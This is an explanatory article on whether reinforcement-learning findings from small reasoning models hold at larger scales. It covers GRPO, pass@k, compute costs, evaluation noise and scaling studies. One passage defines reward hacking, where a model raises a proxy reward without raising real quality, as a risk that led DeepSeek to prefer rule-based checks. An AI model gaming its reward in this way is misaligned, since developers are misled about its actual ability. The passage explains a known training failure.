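# Do reinforcement-learning results from reasoning models under 2 billion parameters hold for larger models and other training data?

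## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and what it means for a result to transfer

A large language model is a program that predicts text using parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "1.5B" model has 1.5 billion. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to solve mathematics and programming problems. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the published research on this training used small models (fewer than 2 billion parameters) and trained them on mathematics problems. The systems that companies offer to the public can be hundreds of times larger, and their training covers more subjects. Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones and some do not, and explaining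 what "carry over" means requires a few definitions.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing. The developer starts with random parameters and a huge collection of text, then adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. This objective weights every token equally, whatever the quality of the passage (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. So a base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning under study, may already have learned from plenty of worked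 reasoning.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token objective to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. When a stronger model supplies the responses, the procedure is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples assembled while building its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, with similar design and pretraining data. The smallest of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is the base model in a large share of small-model studies. Although it is small, it learned its reasoning habits from a model with 671 billion parameters.

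Reinforcement learning can then start from either a pretrained or a distilled model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each training problem comes with a reference answer or a set of tests, but the model gets no worked solution. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete answers to each problem. Each answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A program checks the final result and typically awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

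### How GRPO turns marks into updates

The common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

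$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down. The original algorithm also clips how far a single update can move a token's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

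If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so each correct answer, being rarer, weighs three times as much as each wrong one.

If the eight answers are all wrong or all right, they all receive the same reward, 0 or 1. No reward differs from the mean, so the update is zero. The model has used computing time to generate eight answers and learned nothing from them. How often this happens depends on how well the difficulty of the problems fits the model, and for small models that can determine whether training works at all.

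*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers out of G, the update for a problem equals a contrast between its correct and incorrect answers multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.433 when two out of eight are correct, and 0.331 when one out of eight is correct.

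Two popular variants of GRPO handle this number differently. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, discards the groups in which all answers agree and samples new problems until the batch is full. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this step for mathematics but notes that the discarded problems still use up rollouts. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops the division by the standard deviation, so the multiplier becomes the standard deviation squared. A problem with one success in eight then counts for 44% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division favours questions whose answers vary little in correctness, which is the reason to remove it. It also notes that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers,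 which may be valuable to learn from.

A larger model will usually solve more of a fixed set of problems, so its groups will contain more correct answers, and GRPO and Dr. GRPO will weight the same problems differently than they did for the small model. The formulas don't guarantee that the method that works better at 1.5B parameters will also work better at 32B.

### Checking programs and learned reward models

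A checking program applies a fixed rule. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the reference, and for code, it runs tests. This works only for problems where someone can write such a rule. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The DAPO team used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer, which a simple program can read without mistakes. *DAPO* awards 1 and −1 where *DeepSeek-R1* awards 1 and 0, but subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives identical advantages.

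A reward model is a neural network trained to score answers. In the classic version, people compare pairs of responses and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO using scores from a reward model rather than from a program that checks answers. The team had labelled the reward model's training data by whether the answers were correct.

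The difference matters because both kinds of score are proxy rewards. Training raises the proxy, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy without a rise in the true reward. A reward model learns its scores from examples and can be wrong about answers unlike them, and long training may produce such answers. DeepSeek cited this risk, and the resources needed to retrain reward models, when it chose rules for reasoning problems. It kept reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule was available. Checking programs are safer than reward models, but they can still accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, or code with errors that the tests miss.

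### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually report the outcome of training as pass@1, the share of test problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

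$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With eight answers and two correct, pass@1 is 25%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to pick four answers out of eight and 15 ways to pick four wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

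The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems in two out of eight attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other after training, both measures are 50%. Pass@1 has doubled and pass@4 has fallen by more than a third, so a study that reported only one measure would miss either the gain or the loss.

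### Direction, size and ranking

A result can hold for larger models in at least three senses. The direction of the effect, its size, or the ranking of methods can stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A raises a 1.5B model's pass@1 from 30% to 42% and method B raises it from 30% to 38%. On a 32B model, A raises it from 60% to 63% and B from 60% to 65%. The direction has transferred, since both methods help at both sizes, but A's gain has shrunk from twelve points to three and the ranking has reversed. Someone relying on the small experiment would have been right to use reinforcement learning on the 32B model but would have picked the wrong method.

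The size of an effect is the hardest of these to pin down, because it depends on the unit. A model that starts at 95% cannot gain twelve points. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the logarithm of the share of problems left unsolved, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts the same as a fall from 20% to 10%. An effect that stays constant in that unit can therefore shrink in percentage points.

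### What changes between one study and the next

The most obvious change is parameter count. Tan and colleagues isolate it about as well as possible by training seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, with the same architecture, algorithm and problems. However, they order the problems from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves each one, so the order may suit the smallest model less well than a 7B model.

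Model families differ in design and pretraining corpus, so a 1B Llama model may behave less like a 1.5B Qwen model than their similar sizes suggest. Tan and colleagues therefore repeat their experiment on Llama 3 models.

Reinforcement-learning corpora can differ in the number, difficulty and subject of their problems. Small studies mostly use mathematics, while DeepSeek's reasoning corpus combined 26,000 mathematics questions with programming, science and logic. A change of training corpus is easily confused with a change of test. Testing a model trained on mathematics on programming problems measures out-of-domain performance, meaning performance on a different kind of problem from those in training, while testing it on new mathematics problems measures in-domain performance. Neither test shows how the model would have performed if it had been trained on programming.

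Studies also differ in how long they train their models. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, limited each run to 24 hours on four graphics processors, whereas DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, for 10,400 steps. But small models can also be trained for a long time. *JustRL* (2025) describes a run of 4,380 steps on a 1.5B model.

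Studies often change several of these at once, sometimes unintentionally. DeepSeek's distilled models differ in their starting model as well as their size. The 1.5B and 7B models start from Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised for mathematics, the 14B and 32B models from the general Qwen2.5, and the 8B and 70B models from Llama. A researcher who finds an effect in the 1.5B model but not in the 32B one cannot tell whether size or mathematical pretraining made the difference. Separate papers can differ in even more ways. Dang and Ngo trained a distilled 1.5B model, sampling six answers per step of at most 4,096 tokens each. The DAPO team trained an undistilled 32B model on different problems, sampling 16 answers per problem of up to 20,480 tokens each.

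### Why the 1.5B Qwen model became the usual test object

Researchers use 1.5B models mainly because of cost, since a university group can train one on a handful of processors, but also because the models are readily available. In DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented the distilled models as a resource for research into the mechanisms of long reasoning. Dang and Ngo chose the smallest for its balance of efficiency and reasoning potential, and they could compare their results with those of other teams that had trained 1.5B models. Each such study adds results for comparison, which makes the same choice more convenient for the next team. As a result, the evidence for a finding can come from a single model family for a while. For example, according to the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models*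 (2025), SimpleRL-Zoo was the first study to observe verification behaviour, in which a model checks its own work, in small models outside the Qwen2.5 series.

A subtler reason, and a more troubling one for transfer, is that researchers want a model on which training has a visible effect. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after rejecting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacked the basic skills for the task. It also ruled out models that were already so good at the task that training had little left to change. This is sensible for one experiment, but across a whole literature it means that the models in published studies are disproportionately those on which reinforcement learning has a visible effect. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which relies mainly on the same Qwen model, warns that its conclusions may not hold for other tasks, model families or scales,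 and adds results from a Llama model as a partial check.

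## What a 1.5-billion-parameter study costs and what it finds

Training a 1.5B model by reinforcement learning can cost less than $10 or more than $20,000, depending mostly on how long the run lasts. Most studies report results on the same few mathematics tests. AIME24 (the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination) has 30 questions, AMC23 (from the 2023 American Mathematics Competition) has 40, and MATH-500 has 500. Several well-known gains on these tests disappeared when another team remeasured them.

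### Open-RS: one day on four GPUs

Dang and Ngo asked how much a small model could improve in 24 hours of training on four Nvidia A40s, graphics processors (GPUs) with 48 GB of memory each. Those 96 GPU-hours cost about $42 at cloud prices. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and filtered two existing collections of mathematics problems. From the 59,029 questions in the first, called s1, they kept those whose solutions had a clearly marked final answer. They then dropped questions that were trivial for the 1.5B model and used a 7B model to remove noisy or multi-part ones, which left 18,615. Filtering the second collection, DeepScaleR, left 21,044.

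Dang and Ngo ran three experiments. In the first, they trained the model on the 18,615 problems and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. AMC23 accuracy rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps, then fell below 60% after step 200, and the model began to write unreadable text and switch from English to other languages. They suspected that the problems were too hard for the length limit, since the model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

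The second experiment used 6,000 of the filtered problems and 1,000 easier ones. Within 50 to 100 steps, scores rose from 63% to 80% on AMC23 and from 83% to 85% on MATH-500, but they declined again after 150 to 200 steps. The third experiment used the same 7,000 problems, with a higher reward for short correct answers and an instruction to reply only in English. Answer lengths became steadier and the AMC23 score reached 72.5%, but the model started mixing languages again after 200 steps.

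Dang and Ngo saved one copy of the model from each experiment, after 100, 50 and 50 steps, and named them Open-RS1, Open-RS2 and Open-RS3. Their abstract reports 80% on AMC23 and 46.7% on AIME24, the latter higher than OpenAI's o1-preview, but these scores come from different models. Open-RS2 scored 80% on AMC23 but 30.0% on AIME24, only slightly above the model's 28.8% before training. Open-RS3 scored 46.7% on AIME24, or 14 questions out of 30, and 72.5% on AMC23.

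The study found that the model improved quickly for very little money, but training became unstable after about 200 steps.

### JustRL: 120 times the computing

*JustRL* trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps without a collapse, so the instability is not a general property of 1.5B models. Its recipe differed from Dang and Ngo's in several ways, including a limit of about 15,000 tokens per answer and batches of 256 problems with eight answers each, so we can't tell from this comparison what kept training stable.

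JustRL uses plain GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and fixed settings. Its one addition is a looser upper clip, which lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% relative to the old policy before clipping takes effect, but fall by only 20%. The team applied the same settings to a second model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Each run took 32 Nvidia A800s about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. Dang and Ngo's cost estimates for other projects imply a price of about $1.89 an hour for an A100, a closely related processor. At that price, one JustRL model costs around $22,000, about 500 times as much as Open-RS.

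Both models improved by a large margin. Averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks, the DeepSeek model rose from 37.7% to 54.9% and the Nemotron model from 56.7% to 64.3%. On AIME24, with 32 attempts per question, the DeepSeek model rose from 29.9% to 52.6% and the Nemotron model from 58.8% to 69.7%. ProRL-V2, which trained the same DeepSeek base in nine stages with changing settings, averaged 53.1%. The DeepSeek model scored slightly higher with about half the estimated tokens. Its average stopped improving after step 4,380 and was 54.6% at step 4,860.

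The team then tried two popular additions, each for more than 3,000 steps. The first was a penalty on overlong answers, taken from DAPO's successful 32B recipe. With it, the AIME24 score levelled off at about 50% instead of 55%. Adding a more forgiving answer checker, meant to avoid rejecting correct answers in unusual formats, lowered the plateau to about 45%. In both cases the model's choice of next token became much less varied, which suggests that it had stopped exploring. The penalty seems not to have transferred from the larger model to the smaller one, but size may not be the reason, because DAPO also differed in starting from an undistilled model.

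Each of these tests would have taken almost 8,000 GPU-hours at the pace of the main run. The team says it lacked the computing power for extensive controlled comparisons, and it reports no repeats with other random seeds. The overall gains are big enough that the lack of repeats doesn't matter much, but the five-point differences between variants are less certain.

### What a larger model adds to the bill

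The compute a study needs depends on more than parameter count. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on an 8B model with runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, not much more than JustRL used on a 1.5B model. The paper puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Run | Model size | Hardware | GPU-hours |
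|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS, one run (Dang and Ngo) | 1.5B | 4 A40s, 24 hours | 96 |
| DeepScaleR, as Dang and Ngo estimate it | 1.5B | 8 A100s, 240 hours | 1,920 |
| *JustRL*, one model | 1.5B | 32 A800s, about 15 days | about 11,500 |
| One comparison run (Khatri and colleagues) | 8B | GB200s | up to 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | H800s | 100,000 |

A GB200 does far more work in an hour than an A40, so the hours in the table understate the gap between low-compute and high-compute runs.

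Memory is the first limit on model size. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A 1.5B model therefore needs 24 GB, a 7B model 112 GB and a 32B model 512 GB. A 72B model needs about 1.15 TB, or fifteen 80 GB GPUs, before it generates any rollouts.

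A small run needs more than 24 GB, since the GPU must also hold intermediate results and a working copy of the model that generates answers. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) found that full training of models with at most 1.5B parameters was infeasible on a single 48 GB A40.

Computation also grows with model size. The usual estimate is 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, so repeating the JustRL run on a 72B model with the same number of tokens would take 48 times as much computation, or about 550,000 GPU-hours.

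Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, offer a way to divide such a bill. For a policy with N parameters, a reward model with R parameters (zero for a checking program) and T tokens of rollouts, their estimate is

$$F = c_{\text{fwd}}\,(N + R)\,T + c_{\text{bwd}}\,N f\,T$$

if the policy trains on every token that it generates. The first term covers generating and scoring the rollouts and the second covers the updates. The factor f is 1 for full training. With 2 and 6 for the two constants and a checking program as the reward, generation takes a quarter of the arithmetic and updates take the rest. Generation usually takes a larger share of the time than that, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and GPUs are inefficient at such work.

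By the JustRL team's estimate, discarding all-right and all-wrong groups throws away about half of what the DeepSeek 1.5B model generates.

Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B under equal budgets. They cut the number of steps in proportion to size, so the 1.5B model trained for 65 steps and the 7B model for 14. By the same rule, a 72B model would train for one step. Models compared at equal budgets therefore differ in training length as well as size.

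A reward model increases computation proportionally more for small policies than for large ones. If a 7B reward model processes every rollout, the first term of the formula becomes 5.7 times as large for a 1.5B policy but only 1.1 times as large for a 72B one. In Wilhelm and Kao's 3B experiments, updates took 72% of the computing in the best runs with rule-based rewards and about 44% in the best runs with a process reward model.

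The formula nearly determines both numbers, so they don't show how much learning each kind of reward needs. With the constants above and Wilhelm and Kao's setting of f at about 0.85, it gives 72% for any rule-based run, whatever its length, and 43% for a 3B policy with a 7B reward model. They warn that the lower share does not mean that process rewards require less learning. Their accounting is useful, but it doesn't show which split is best. When they tested whether the share spent on updates could predict a run's reward, a constant did better on average than any of their curves.

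A study also needs repeated runs, because two runs of the same recipe end at different scores when the order of the problems and the sampled answers differ. The size of the difference depends on the set-up. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three independent runs of one method differed by only about 0.3 points.

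*What Broke & Why* calculates how many seeds per method are needed for a difference between two methods to be credible, given the variation in its own runs. A 5-point difference needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 99. For Open-RS, running 16 seeds of each method would cost about $1,300, which a university group can afford. The same comparison with an 8B model, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study.

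Academic groups differ widely in how much computing they can pay for. Khan and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, used only one A40 GPU for a day, which cost about $7. By late 2024 Harvard's Kempner Institute had 384 H100s and 144 older A100s. A single 16,000-GPU-hour run would occupy all 384 H100s for about 42 hours, and the comparison with 16 seeds per method would occupy them for almost two months. Isambard-AI, the British national machine that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 GPUs and could finish the comparison in about four days if it ran nothing else. Khatri and colleagues write that progress that depends on experiments of this size "sidelines most of the academic community".

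### Training only a few parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for training. The developer freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, replacing a matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix, a correction of rank 32 has about 98,000 adjustable numbers instead of 2.4 million. The frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, because training stores no gradients or Adam averages for them. Memory use falls from 24 GB to about 3 GB for a 1.5B model and from 1.15 TB to about 144 GB for a 72B model, plus memory for the corrections.

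In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used this to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on two L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. They reused the data and rewards of earlier projects, including Open-RS. Their best model averaged 50.6% on six benchmarks, up from 41.2% before training, and scored 43.3% on AIME24. They put its cost at $9, which covers training up to the best checkpoint and evaluating that checkpoint once.

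The $9 excludes the cost of finding that checkpoint. Training for the full pass through the data cost $14, and evaluating all the saved checkpoints cost another $17. The whole project cost $798, of which $288, more than a third, went to evaluation.

LoRA reduces computation much less. The full model still runs to generate each answer, and most of the computation in an update still goes through the frozen weights. In Wilhelm and Kao's accounting, f is at least 0.85, so even a tiny correction saves at most 15% of the update computation and nothing on rollouts. The total computation for repeated seeds falls only by the same proportion as each run.

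In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only how far a model's weights moved along fixed random directions, and shared those amounts across layers. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised fine-tuning, also with 13 numbers, reached 83%. The researchers suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

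This result depends on model size and is stronger for the larger model. When Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged six benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7B model about two thirds of the gain from full training, while training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. The result also depends on model family, since Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Even with so few trained parameters, the experiment was not small, because they tried seven learning rates with three seeds for each update size, and every rollout still came from the full model.

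The small studies disagree about how large the correction should be. Wang and colleagues found little difference between ranks 4 and 64. Khan and colleagues found that rank 8 consistently failed and that rank 256 helped some models, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got worse at MATH-500 at that rank. The runs were short and the scores noisy, so neither result is much evidence of what a larger model would need.

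### How much of a gain is noise

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 questions. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. For the difference between two models with one attempt each, the standard error is about 12 points and the interval extends 23 points either way. A gain of three points is a single question.

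The calculation treats every question as equally hard, but a model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never, so repeated runs on the same 30 questions vary less than it predicts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the untrained DeepSeek 1.5B model ten times and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME24. Averaging ten runs reduces that to 1.5 points, and averaging 32 to about 0.9. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reports a similar 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 samples.

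Many published scores come from fewer samples. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% under three seeds, with eight answers per question. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points for single rounds of evaluation. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that a three-point gain from one round is usually noise.

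Larger models have the same problem, because the test is just as short for them. *TGRL* (2026) reports a typical spread of 1 to 4 points between seeds at 14B and 32B, even with 16 samples per question. A thousand runs would show precisely how well a model does on these 30 problems, but not how well it would do on another 30.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the test conditions while keeping the model fixed. Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same Open-RS model on different computing clusters changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points. They then evaluated the published 1.5B models on one standard set-up, with ten runs each on AIME and AMC23. Wang and colleagues did their own ten-run evaluations. The table compares both sets of scores with those Dang and Ngo had listed, all in percent.

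| Model | AIME24: Dang and Ngo | AIME24: Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME24: Wang and colleagues | AMC23: Dang and Ngo | AMC23: Hochlehnert and colleagues | AMC23: Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before RL | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 62.9 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 80.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
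| STILL-3 | 32.5 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 68.3 |

Neither of Open-RS's headline results held up under re-evaluation. Its AIME24 score dropped from the reported 46.7% to 30%, about one point above the starting model. Its reported 17-point gain on AMC23 shrank to 1.5 points in one re-evaluation and became a 1.5-point loss in the other. Since these gains do not hold at 1.5B parameters, there is no point in asking whether they hold at 32B.

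The original 46.7% is almost four standard deviations above the average that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model, so ordinary variation between runs does not quite explain it. Wang and colleagues also got a high score for Open-RS3, 43.3%, in a single run. Their evaluation software was the same as Dang and Ngo's, so the two teams may have shared a default seed or some other setting that happened to suit the model.

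DeepScaleR does better, keeping a gain of about eight points on AIME24 in both re-evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar gain on the 2025 AIME and smaller ones on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. They concluded that, of the models trained from the DeepSeek 1.5B model, only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant improvements.

That verdict may be too harsh on one or two of the others. The standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues report are for single runs, and the standard error of a ten-run average is about a third as large. FastCuRL, another model trained from the same base, averaged 36.3% on AIME24 against 28.7% for the base, a gap of almost four standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues take its smaller gain on AIME25, 4.7 points instead of 7.6, as a sign of overfitting, but each gain has an error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. Open-RS3's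 one-point gain is well within the error, whether for single runs or for the average.

The starting model mattered a great deal. Hochlehnert and colleagues found clear improvements at both 1.5B and 7B when they evaluated models trained from the undistilled Qwen2.5-Math. One of these, Oat-Zero, scored 73.5% on MATH-500 at 1.5B, up from 51.7%, and 79.4% at 7B, up from 64.3%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions scored slightly higher, at 74.7% and 82.9%, so ordinary instruction tuning can produce similar gains.

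Tina shows how choosing among checkpoints can create an apparent gain. Its best model comes from step 450 of a run that Wang and colleagues evaluated every 50 steps. The average score was 43.6% at step 400, 50.6% at step 450 and 43.1% at step 500, and the mean over all 17 checkpoints was 46.0%. A model's ability is unlikely to rise and fall by seven points in 100 steps of gentle training, so much of the peak is probably luck.

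The starting score in that comparison, 41.2%, was also unluckily low, and it comes from a single evaluation. With the ten-run AIME and AMC23 scores that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere, the same six-benchmark average is 44.5%. The gain of more than nine points then shrinks to about 1.5 for a typical checkpoint. Wang and colleagues ran their own ten-run check on a different Tina model and found that its best checkpoint beat the base by an average of 2.5 points over seven benchmarks.

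This affects Wang and colleagues' comparisons between methods even more. They suggest that the quality and diversity of training data can matter more than quantity, because the best checkpoint from a run on 7,000 problems scored 1.3 points higher than the best from a run on 94,000. They also found that GRPO and Dr. GRPO both scored about 49.5%. Neither result establishes a ranking to test in larger models.

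More repeats and more questions make small effects measurable. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) repeated its 1.5B training with five seeds, using a method that learns from stored answers. On AIME24, the gain over the baseline was 0.7 points, which is too small to be evidence of an improvement when the standard deviations are nearly 3. Averaged over all benchmarks, the score rose from 36.1% to 37.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a paired test gave a p-value of about 0.008.

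### Baselines that start too low

More samples do not help if the starting model is tested under poor conditions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025 and compared the reported starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in *A Sober Look*. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores well below those in the other sources, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

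An evaluation can understate a model's ability by using an unsuitable prompt format, a poor sampling temperature or too short a token limit, or by failing to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. Reinforcement learning then raises the score by teaching the model to put its answer in the expected place or finish within the limit, but the model may be no better at mathematics. A different prompt could have produced the same gain without any training.

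One of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with deliberately useless ones, and reported gains on MATH-500 of 28.8 points for correct rewards and 21.4 for random ones. It gave the model's score before training as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. If the paper's final scores were right, starting from 64.3% would shrink the gains to about 14 points for correct rewards and 6 for random ones.

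This kind of correction compares one team's trained model with another team's baseline. A better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too, leaving the gain intact. Settling this requires running both models through the same evaluation, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and the individual answers behind each score. Until then, the size of many gains is unknown, but the analysis does not show that they are zero.

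Newer studies also measure gains from baselines lower than those reported elsewhere. Khan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR further and reported a rise on AIME24 from 28.9% to 40.0%. But DeepScaleR scored 37.0% in both ten-run evaluations and 40.2% in the JustRL team's, so the further training may have added three points or nothing. The 13-parameter study reports a 15-point gain on GSM8K from a baseline of 76%. A table in the same paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists 88.2% for the model before training and 91.8% after 13-parameter training on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points.

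JustRL's gains look more reliable. JustRL measured the base and trained models with the same scripts and used a second model to recognize correct answers in unexpected formats, which removes one reason a baseline score can be too low. Its 23-point gain on AIME24 is also far larger than the one-point noise of a 32-sample average. This is the small-model result most worth repeating at 32B or 72B, but it is also one of the most expensive to repeat because it took about 11,500 GPU-hours to produce.

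## The same training run from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan and colleagues used the same training recipe on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, which avoids most of the problems of comparing separate studies. Training lowered the error at every size, but the error fell much faster in the larger models. The small models' results were therefore a good guide to whether training would help larger models, but not to how much. Because the study used only one training method, it doesn't show whether a ranking of methods would carry over from small models to large ones.

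At each size, the researchers trained the base model and the instruct model, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. They used standard GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with the same learning rate, batches of 512 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer for every size. They ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 problems held back from the same collection. They call the share of those 500 problems that a model gets wrong its test loss.

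### The formula

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the error of each model fell in a roughly straight line as training went on. Tan and colleagues describe these lines with

$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

L is the error rate, N is the number of parameters, and X is the amount of computation or the number of training problems used in reinforcement learning. E(N) sets the height of the line for each model size. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency, or how fast the error falls as X grows.

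The second equation describes how that slope depends on model size. Kmax is the upper limit on the slope, however large the model, and N₀ is the size at which the slope reaches half of Kmax. Doubling the parameters almost doubles the slope for models much smaller than N₀, but hardly changes it for models much larger than N₀.

For base models and computation, the fit to sizes up to 32B gives a Kmax of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion. The slope for a 1.5B model is then 0.152/(1 + 17.4/1.5) ≈ 0.012, so ten times as much computation cuts its error by 2.7% (10^−0.012 ≈ 0.973). For a 32B model, the slope is 0.152/(1 + 17.4/32) ≈ 0.098, and the same increase cuts the error by 20%.

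The gap is also large in percentage points. The paper's table of variation between runs lists a mean error of 91.3% for the 1.5B base model and 49.4% for the 32B one. From those levels, ten times the computation would lower the 1.5B model's error by 2.5 points, to 88.8%, and the 32B model's by 10 points, to 39.4%. Halving the 32B model's error would take about 1,100 times the computation. For the 1.5B model the formula gives a factor of about 10²⁵, so its curve is flat in practice.

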